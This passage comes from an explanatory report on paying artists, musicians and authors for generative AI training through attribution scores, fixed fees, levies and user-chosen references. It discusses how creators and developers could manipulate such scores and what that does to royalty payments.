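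The two methods ranked artists about equally well, but the sizes of their scores differed by a factor of more than 1,000. A factor that is the same for everyone cancels out if a platform divides a fixed pool in proportion to the scores, but not in Zhang and colleagues' contract, where the score multiplies revenue directly. A platform could correct the scale by retraining the model without each catalogue, but then it would already have the true contributions that the scores were meant to estimate. The correction also differs from artist to artist, so a platform could overpay some of them even with a fixed pool.

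The second setting used the same kind of note-generating model and pop transcriptions as Deng and colleagues. The researchers left out each of 100 artists in turn, generated 500 outputs per model and tested LoGra and TRAK. No artist came close to the threshold. LoGra did better than TRAK, and their scores differed in size by a factor of about 10 trillion.

This seems to conflict with Deng and colleagues, several of whom also wrote this paper, who considered royalties feasible because LoGra achieved a correlation of 0.410. But that test measured only how well LoGra ranked the effects of removing random subsets, each of which mixed many artists' music. Paying an artist requires knowing how large an effect that artist's catalogue has.

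Current methods close about 10 percent of the welfare gap between no attribution and perfect attribution. Closing half of it would take a signal-to-noise ratio 25 to 40 times better than today's, according to Zhang and colleagues' simulation. The target depends on how one counts the loss, which the paper gives as

loss = variance of payment × (1 − informativeness)² / (2 × risk aversion)

If the variance stayed the same, a signal-to-noise ratio of about 0.41 would be enough to cut this loss to half its level without attribution. That is roughly eight times the 0.05 in the worked example, so current scores are far too noisy by either measure.

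### How far the model supports fixed fees

The finding that scores for individual catalogues are noisy comes from small experiments, though it does not depend on the payment theory. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned existing models on small collections, and with 200 clips the margin of error for most artists' correlations included zero. They also retrained only once per catalogue, so some of the disagreement between scores and retraining may come from chance in training rather than from the attribution methods.

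The recommendation to pay fixed fees depends on further assumptions, most importantly about how averse creators are to risk. Zhang and colleagues assumed a risk aversion of 2 for their main results rather than measuring it. With an informativeness of 0.048, a risk aversion of 0.05 would give a royalty rate of about 95 percent. An independent musician who has to pay rent may be very averse to uncertain income, while a large label can spread the risk over thousands of catalogues. The same noisy scores could therefore justify a fixed fee for the musician and a royalty for the label.

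The experiments may also overstate the risk. They measured informativeness across single outputs, while the model's payments cover a billing period such as a month. Suppose a catalogue contributes 1 point to an average output, and the estimate for each output has an error with a standard deviation of 20 points. Over a million outputs, independent errors would largely cancel, leaving the total uncertain by only about 2 percent. Errors that always favour the same artist would not cancel, however, and the wrong signs and differing scales in the experiment suggest that some errors do this.

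The basic model also treats the music as fixed. In an extension where creators can put more effort into improving their music, royalties give them a reason to do so, and the rate that makes the best use of this incentive is about 98 percent at the paper's example settings. Extra effort cannot improve songs already in a catalogue, so the incentive matters mainly for licences that cover future work.

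Better attribution does not necessarily leave creators better off. With a single platform, the fixed fee is just high enough for the creator to sign, so the platform keeps the gain. Creators do better when platforms compete for exclusive licences, because the winner has to match what the second-best platform could offer. A platform with weaker attribution gains nothing from improving it until it overtakes the leader, so it may not invest. AI-generated music can also take listeners from human recordings, which reduces what creators would earn without a deal and therefore lowers the fee the platform has to pay.

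Finally, even a perfectly informative score would not solve the problem of substitutes. The contract would still pay the illustrator less for output B because her imitators' pictures were also in the training data.

### Smoothing the scores

Royalties also give creators a reason to alter their scores if they can do so before the platform pays. Suppose a creator's true scores are 2 in one month and 10 in the next, and the creator reports 4 and 8. The total is still 12, so the expected payment is the same, but the variance is three-quarters lower, which benefits a creator who dislikes risk.

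Zhang and colleagues prove that no contract with a fixed fee and a constant royalty rate can remove this gain. Other kinds of interference are easier to deal with. Adding random noise to the scores harms the creator, and monitoring can deter a creator from inflating the average. Smoothing doesn't change the average, so a check on total payments would not reveal it. A statistical test could detect a reduction in variation of 30 percent or more at least 95 percent of the time, but it would need about 50 payment periods, which is more than four years of monthly payments.

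The remedy is to keep creators from handling the scores. The researchers suggest that the platform compute them, with oversight from an outside auditor, a collecting society or a body set up by a regulator.

### Schemes from companies and collecting societies

The commercial schemes do not yet provide evidence that answers these concerns. Sureel AI, founded in 2022, is one of the main suppliers of attribution technology for music. In September 2025, it was one of the first two startups to join a pilot of a collective AI licence run by STIM, the Swedish collecting society, according to Interspace Music's *Warner Music Group Acquires AI Technology Firm Sureel AI*.

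Warner Music Group announced on 10 June 2026 that it had agreed to buy Sureel. Warner says in its press release that Sureel's technology creates "AI DNA" for every work by breaking it into parts and tracing how AI models use them. It also says that Sureel's registry holds millions of music assets and that the system could extend to images and video. The release calls the technology "multi-patented" but gives no accuracy figures, cites no outside test and does not mention paying creators.

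Some researchers doubt that anyone can determine how much one work contributed to a model trained on tens of millions of works, according to a Billboard report cited by 陳 (2026) in *華納音樂買下Sureel，強化AI時代音樂版權追蹤*, on the Taiwanese site iThome. Sureel had long argued for attribution by an independent third party, according to the same article. Warner, which now owns Sureel, says it will continue as a standalone platform for the whole industry, but Warner's own artists would be among those paid. Other labels would have good reason to ask for an outside audit.

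In July 2026, Sureel AI and Symphonic Distribution announced a partnership meant to let independent artists and labels earn money from AI if they opt in.

In the same month, the Canadian company Musical AI announced a collaboration with SOCAN (2026), which collects royalties for more than 200,000 songwriters, composers and publishers. Musical AI says it analyses a generated track and assesses the influence of recordings and compositions separately. This matters for payment because a label may own a recording while a songwriter owns the composition. SOCAN will recognise the company as an approved partner for attribution services, but Hypebot's *SOCAN and Musical AI to Track (and Eventually Pay) Creators* (2026) notes that the deal does not immediately create a royalty system.

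SOCAN tells its members that the project will test whether the technology is "accurate and reliable enough" to support payment. The pilot will apply Musical AI's existing tools to publicly available AI-generated tracks. This could show whether the tools give consistent and plausible results. But without the models and their training data, nobody can check the scores by retraining the models, and the tools may be measuring only resemblance.

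A blind test that included catalogues the model was never trained on, like the one suggested for expert evidence in court, would be more convincing. Neither Warner's release nor SOCAN's mentions such a test.

### Samples and proxies in existing royalties

Defenders of these schemes can reply that music royalties have never been based on exact measurements of anyone's contribution. Collecting societies have long estimated radio play from samples. Under a blanket licence, a business pays one fee for a whole repertoire. Deng and colleagues describe how Spotify puts its income into pools and divides each pool among rights holders according to their share of all streams, regardless of why a subscriber joined or which song kept them subscribed.

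The choice of proxy can change payments as much as the choice of attribution method. Suppose two subscribers pay $10 each. One plays artist A's songs 90 times, and the other plays artist B's songs 10 times. If the service divides the $20 in proportion to streams, A receives $18 and B receives $2. Under the user-centric model, which SoundCloud and Deezer use, each subscriber's money goes only to the artists that subscriber plays, so A and B receive $10 each. Musicians disagree about which model is fairer, and they don't expect a laboratory test to settle the question.

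This defence is strong on consent. People who join a scheme can agree on a rule because it is simple, affordable or better than nothing, without having to prove to a court that it measures causes. The defence also shows why imperfect measurement can be acceptable. A song that accounts for 1 percent of radio plays will usually fall between 0.8 and 1.2 percent in a random sample of 10,000 plays, and between 0.98 and 1.02 percent in a sample of a million. A collecting society can choose how accurate to be by deciding how large a sample to pay for.

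Sampling generated songs or pictures, as Wang and colleagues propose, works in the same way. The analogy is weaker for the attribution scores. A larger sample reduces random error, but it doesn't correct a method that systematically gives one artist twice the correct score. An auditor can also check streams and radio plays against a log, whereas a creator who doubts an influence score would need the developer to retrain the model to check it.

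Content ID is the closest precedent, because it uses software to find music in other people's work. Rights holders mostly choose to collect money from matching videos rather than have them taken down, according to research that Deng and colleagues cite. The system remains an industry standard despite complaints about false matches. But it looks for recordings that are actually present, and a person can settle a dispute by listening. It is therefore a good model for paying the festival poster's owner when a service produces output A, but nobody can settle a dispute over output B by looking at the picture.

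The blanket licence is the precedent that best fits today's attribution methods, because it does not require tracing individual outputs. A developer could pay a collecting society a fixed fee to cover the illustrator's catalogue and many others. The members would still have to decide how to divide the fee, perhaps by number of works or past earnings. Noisy influence scores could also carry a small weight in the formula.

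## How payment by influence can be gamed, and the alternatives

If an influence score carries even a small weight in a payment formula, people have a reason to push it in their favour. The experiments that measured attribution accuracy used works and models that nobody had altered for money. In a royalty scheme, creators control the files they submit, and developers control how the model trains. A creator needs access to the scores to smooth them from month to month, but the manipulations below don't require it.

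### Creators who alter their submissions

In *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) consider a developer that retrains its model regularly and, for each test item, pays the owners of the 100 training items with the highest scores. In most of the image tests, the model first trained on 10,000 pictures. Honest contributors then added 900 more, and a dishonest one added 100 with changes too small for people to notice. The dishonest contributor could not see the other contributors' files, the model's parameters or the scores.

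The researchers tried two attacks. In the shadow attack, the dishonest contributor knew what kind of data the developer used and how the developer trained the model. In the outlier attack, the contributor could only ask the model for predictions. The table shows the dishonest contributor's share of all payments.

| Model and attribution method | Unaltered files | Shadow attack | Outlier attack | Random noise |
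|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple digit classifier, influence function | 0.98% | 4.77% | 6.31% | 0.97% |
| Small neural network for digits, TRAK | 1.12% | 4.67% | 6.68% | 1.17% |
| Larger network for photographs, TRAK | 0.95% | 2.13% | 1.76% | 1.25% |
| Small language model, TRAK | 0.35% | – | 0.92% | – |

Across all the tests, including one that used the Shapley value to set payments, the share rose to between 2.1 and 4.6 times its original size in the shadow attack and between 1.9 and 6.4 times in the outlier attack. The paper gives these results as "at least 200%" and "185% to as much as 643%", which express the new share as a percentage of the old one, so 200% means a doubling. Random noise of similar strength made little difference for the digits but raised the share by about a third for the photographs, so not all of the increase for the photographs came from the design of the attack.

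The outlier attack works because many attribution methods give high scores to unusual training items, including those with large gradients. Most of the tests used image classifiers, and the language model was the only generative model tested. The attacks also assume that the developer keeps most of its training data from one round to the next. Paying only for files collected before the payments were announced could protect a scheme, but it would exclude new work. A scheme also couldn't treat every altered picture as an attempt to cheat, because Glaze makes barely noticeable changes too.

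A similar weakness exists when several organisations, such as hospitals, train one model together without sharing their data. In *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026) let one of ten participants manipulate what it sent to the shared model. In one test, that participant moved from last place to second, and its share of the credit rose from 5.5 to 16.8 percent. A standard filter for suspicious contributions did no better than picking a participant at random. In another test, the model's accuracy rose from 70.1 to 77.2 percent during the attack, so the participant may have earned part of its higher score.

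Switching to a different score may not prevent gaming. Payment could depend on how strongly a model has memorised an example, but Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi (2025) manipulated such scores in *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores*.

*Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (Li, Li and Chen, 2025) offers a partial defence for TRAK. Its method calculates how far the scores could move if the training data changed by a limited amount. It certifies the order of two training items if no change within that limit could reverse their order. On an image classifier, it certified 68.7 percent of pairs, while the usual way of measuring such changes certified none.

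The method also flags unusual items, using a quantity closely related to the h that TRAK leaves out. Checking the 20 percent of items with the highest values found 94.1 percent of the mislabelled ones. But the dishonest contributor in Wang and colleagues' tests kept the labels correct, so this result does not show that the check would catch such an attack.

### Splitting and copying a catalogue

A creator can also raise a Shapley payment without altering any picture. Suppose either the illustrator's catalogue or one imitator's would be enough to produce output B, which is worth 60 points. Each of them receives 30. If the imitator splits its catalogue between two registered companies, each with enough pictures to teach the style, the three contributors are interchangeable and each receives 20. The imitator now collects 40 points for the same pictures, and the illustrator loses 10.

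Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) call this a shell company attack in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 30 logos from each of four brands, then split Google's and Sprite's logos into two groups each. Both brands' shares rose. When they prompted the model for a Vodafone logo, Google and Sprite each received a larger total share than Vodafone.

Their remedy is to calculate a Shapley value for every picture and add up the values in each owner's catalogue. Each owner's total then stays the same however anyone groups the pictures. If the illustrator and the imitator have 200 pictures each, all interchangeable, every picture earns 0.15 points and each owner gets 30, no matter how many companies the imitator sets up.

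The imitator can still gain by copying. If the imitator uploads every picture twice, there are 600 pictures worth 0.1 points each, and the imitator collects 40 points again. Lee and colleagues suggest removing duplicates first, but they consider a general defence against both copying and splitting an open problem. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) describes other remedies that either penalise contributions for resembling one another or divide payments so that copying brings no gain. A penalty for resemblance could hurt the illustrator, however, because her imitators' pictures resemble hers.

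### Developers who lower the scores

A developer has more power over the scores than any creator does. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024) showed that someone could systematically alter the influence scores of simple classifiers. Keating and colleagues tested language models in November 2026, using operations developers already carry out for other reasons.

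The experiment used a model with about 11 million parameters, trained on 20 popular out-of-copyright books from the online library Project Gutenberg. Fifteen of the books were treated as belonging to outside authors who were due payment, and five as free for the developer to use. The experiment was repeated with five different divisions of the books. The model continued 200 extracts, ten from each book, and an independent third party scored the training data at five points in each continuation. At each point, the 1,000 highest-scoring training examples received equal payments. The developer kept the money for the free books.

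The developer could not change the books, the scoring method or the model that the third party examined, and it never saw a score. It could only train the model further before releasing it. In one version, it trained the model again on the outside authors' books. In the others, it also made the model unlearn the free books, mildly or more strongly. The table shows the authors' share of each dollar and two measures of how well the model had learned from their books.

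| Version | Next characters predicted correctly | Continuations matched to the right book | Authors' share, TRAK | Authors' share, LoGra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.1% | 67.4% | $0.72 | $0.72 |
| Further training only | 60.5% | 82.4% | $0.65 | $0.67 |
| With mild unlearning | 58.0% | 79.2% | $0.47 | $0.61 |
| With stronger unlearning | 48.4% | 82.1% | $0.26 | $0.60 |

Further training alone reduced the authors' payments by 9.1 percent under TRAK and 6.9 percent under LoGra. With the stronger unlearning, payments fell by 62.5 percent under TRAK and 16.7 percent under LoGra. Under TRAK, the worst-affected author lost 88.6 percent.

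The authors' payments probably fell because a work's gradients shrink as the model learns it better. Part of a language model's gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct next token. If further training raises p from 0.5 to 0.9, this factor falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Unlearning increases the model's errors on the free books, so their gradients grow and they take more of the top 1,000 places. TRAK also multiplies its scores by an average of 1 − p, which may be why payments fell further under TRAK than under LoGra.

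The evidence only partly supports Keating and colleagues' argument that the developer can get more value from the authors' books while paying less for them. In the manipulated models, style survived much better than content. For the second measure in the table, GPT-4o read each continuation and chose which of the 20 books it sounded like. By this test, the models kept the authors' style and made it easier to recognise. But they became worse at predicting the authors' actual text, even when the only change was further training, and Keating and colleagues suspect overfitting. An overfitted model may repeat names and favourite phrases, which would help GPT-4o recognise a book without making the writing any better.

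The loss of accuracy also limits the developer's gain. In the earlier example, with $1 million in revenue and a $200,000 pool, outside authors would normally receive 72 percent of the pool, or $144,000. A cut of 62.5 percent reduces this to $54,000 and saves the developer $90,000. The developer would lose money overall if the weaker model reduced the service's revenue by more than about a tenth. Further training alone would save only about $13,000, but it also reduced accuracy less.

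The experiment used a very small model and did not check the scores against retraining without the authors' books. It therefore shows that a developer can shift the payments, but not how far the shifted payments were from the books' true influence. Keating and colleagues do not claim that every attribution-based scheme fails. Reserving the whole pool for outside authors, and using the scores only to divide it among them, would remove this particular saving. The developer would then have no reason to favour the free books, though it might still favour one author over another, for example because of a cheaper contract.

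### Fixed fees and levies

A fixed licence fee does not depend on a score, so nobody gains from changing one. But the illustrator would receive the same amount whether users imitated her a million times or never. That amount would depend on what she can negotiate, and a large agency with millions of pictures has a much stronger bargaining position than she does.

Negotiating with every creator separately would also be very expensive. The International Center for Law & Economics discusses blanket licences from a central body as a possible solution, but expects significant hurdles. Gervais and Finlay (2026), in *Collective Management*, favour this approach because each output may draw on the work of countless people. The licensing organisation that published their paper has an interest in this conclusion. In March 2026 the European Parliament urged the European Commission to make voluntary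 collective licensing easier, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training*.

A levy goes further, because the law would make AI companies pay even without a licence agreement. Frank Pasquale and Haochen Sun proposed one in 2024, along with a simple way for creators to opt out of training. Collecting societies could distribute the money. A levy could reach people whom copyright does not help, including artists with a distinctive style. Pasquale, Malone and Ting (2025) warn in *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* that these artists may find it nearly impossible to sell new work once cheap substitutes exist.

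A levy with an opt-out takes away creators' power to set a price. Dividing the money in proportion to past earnings would favour established artists, while dividing it by number of works would reward people who upload many. Sag argues that this kind of collective compensation cannot work at the scale of the internet, where the creators include almost everyone who has ever posted a picture or a paragraph.

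### Payment for being in the training set

A developer can instead pay for every work it trains on. This requires only an accurate list of the works, which an auditor can check far more easily than an influence score. Getty Images, for example, trained a generator only on its licensed library and pays contributors through its existing royalty system (*Dream machine*, 2026). Balan, Gilbert and Collomosse point out in *Content ARCs* that companies disclose little about how they calculate such payments.

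Equal payments can be very small. If the $200,000 pool were split equally among two billion training pictures, the illustrator would earn two cents for her 200 pictures. With a licensed library of two million pictures, she would earn $20. Equal payments also reward quantity, so the developer would have to limit filler and duplicates.

Paying for inclusion can also change how a platform handles creators' own sales. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) studies this with an economic model of a stock-image site. Two creators, one better than the other, sell pictures on the site. Customers can buy from either creator or generate a picture with an AI system trained on both creators' work. If a creator leaves, the site can no longer use her pictures for training.

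Suppose keeping her portfolio on the site costs the weaker creator $100 a month. If the site pays nothing for training, it must keep her pictures cheap enough for her to earn $100 from sales, or she will leave. If it pays her $120 for training, she will stay even if she sells nothing. The site can then raise the price of creators' pictures so that customers move to the AI system, whose quality and price are the same in both cases. In the model, both creators end up with more money, but the weaker one has no customers left, and customers as a group are worse off.

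This result depends on creators being able to withdraw their work. It does not apply to a developer that collects pictures from the open web without asking, because creators could not withdraw their pictures by leaving a site. Paying creators according to how much they contribute to the AI system's quality does not necessarily protect their sales either. In an extension of the model, a creator who had lost her customers and contributed little might earn too little to stay.

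The result means that the illustrator could earn more without continuing her career. She might accept the money, but she would be supplying training data instead of working for clients.

### Letting the user choose the reference

*Attribution-by-Design* (Morreale, Hutiri and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from Sony AI, would change how people use the generator so that nobody has to estimate influence. It separates the works a model trains on from a catalogue of works that users can choose as references, though the two collections may overlap. The proposal is for music but could work for pictures.

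The process has four steps:

1. The user picks one or more reference songs. A user who cannot name a song can describe the music and choose from a list of suggestions.
2. The system checks whether the rights holders allow this use. A musician might permit private use but not commercial release, or let users draw on a whole song but not on its guitar part alone.
3. The model generates new music with the chosen songs as additional input.
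4. The system pays the owners of those songs, with higher rates for commercial use.

An auditor can check the payments against a log of what users chose. If users picked the illustrator's pictures for 10,000 of the service's 20 million outputs, and the service paid one cent per output, she would receive $100. Altering her files to raise an influence score would not change that figure, nor would training the model further.

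However, the log doesn't record how much the chosen work affected the result. A model might make little use of a reference and rely mostly on what it learned in training. Users can also choose different references for elements such as the melody and the guitar, but Morreale and colleagues acknowledge that these elements are hard to separate. If the user doesn't choose a reference for an element, either the model relies on its training or the system picks another song.

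The proposal does not solve how to pay for the training works. Morreale and colleagues suggest a flat rate or royalties based on existing influence estimates as temporary measures, but the royalties would bring back the problems with scores. They also accept that some artists would receive nothing, and suggest public funds or collective licences for these artists. Perhaps only companies with a lot of money and a large catalogue could build such a system.

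New ways to cheat would also appear. A musician could pay people, or run software, to choose the same song thousands of times. A company that owns part of the catalogue could put its own songs at the top of the suggestions. Streaming services and search engines already face these problems, and investigators can look for them in the logs.

### The three outputs under each scheme

The table applies the alternatives to the illustrator's three outputs, assuming that the festival owns the poster.

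| Scheme | Output A (copy of the poster) | Output B (new scene in her style) | Output C (bowl of apples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee | No extra payment unless the licence provides for one | Her fee covers it | Her fee covers it |
| Levy | The festival receives only its usual share | She receives her usual share, and so do her imitators | Everyone receives their usual share |
| Payment for inclusion | The festival is paid once for the poster, or 100 times if copies count | She is paid for her 200 pictures, regardless of this output | All training works earn the same as for any other output |
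| User's choice of reference | The festival is paid if the user chose the poster | She is paid if the user chose her work, and an imitator is paid if the user chose theirs | The owner of the chosen reference is paid, if there is one |

Fixed fees, levies and payment for inclusion are the simplest ways to handle output C, because nobody has to find a source for it, but they do little to distinguish it from output B. Payment based on a user's choice does distinguish them, but someone who wants the illustrator's style could choose an imitator with lower rates. The model might still draw on what it had learned from her pictures, and she would receive nothing for that output.

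Output A needs a separate check under all four schemes. Permission to train on the poster does not necessarily include permission to sell copies of it. Even in Morreale and colleagues' system, a user could choose a different picture and still receive a near duplicate of the poster, because the model had memorised it in training. Payment based on the log would then go to the wrong owner, and only a search for matching works would reveal the mistake.
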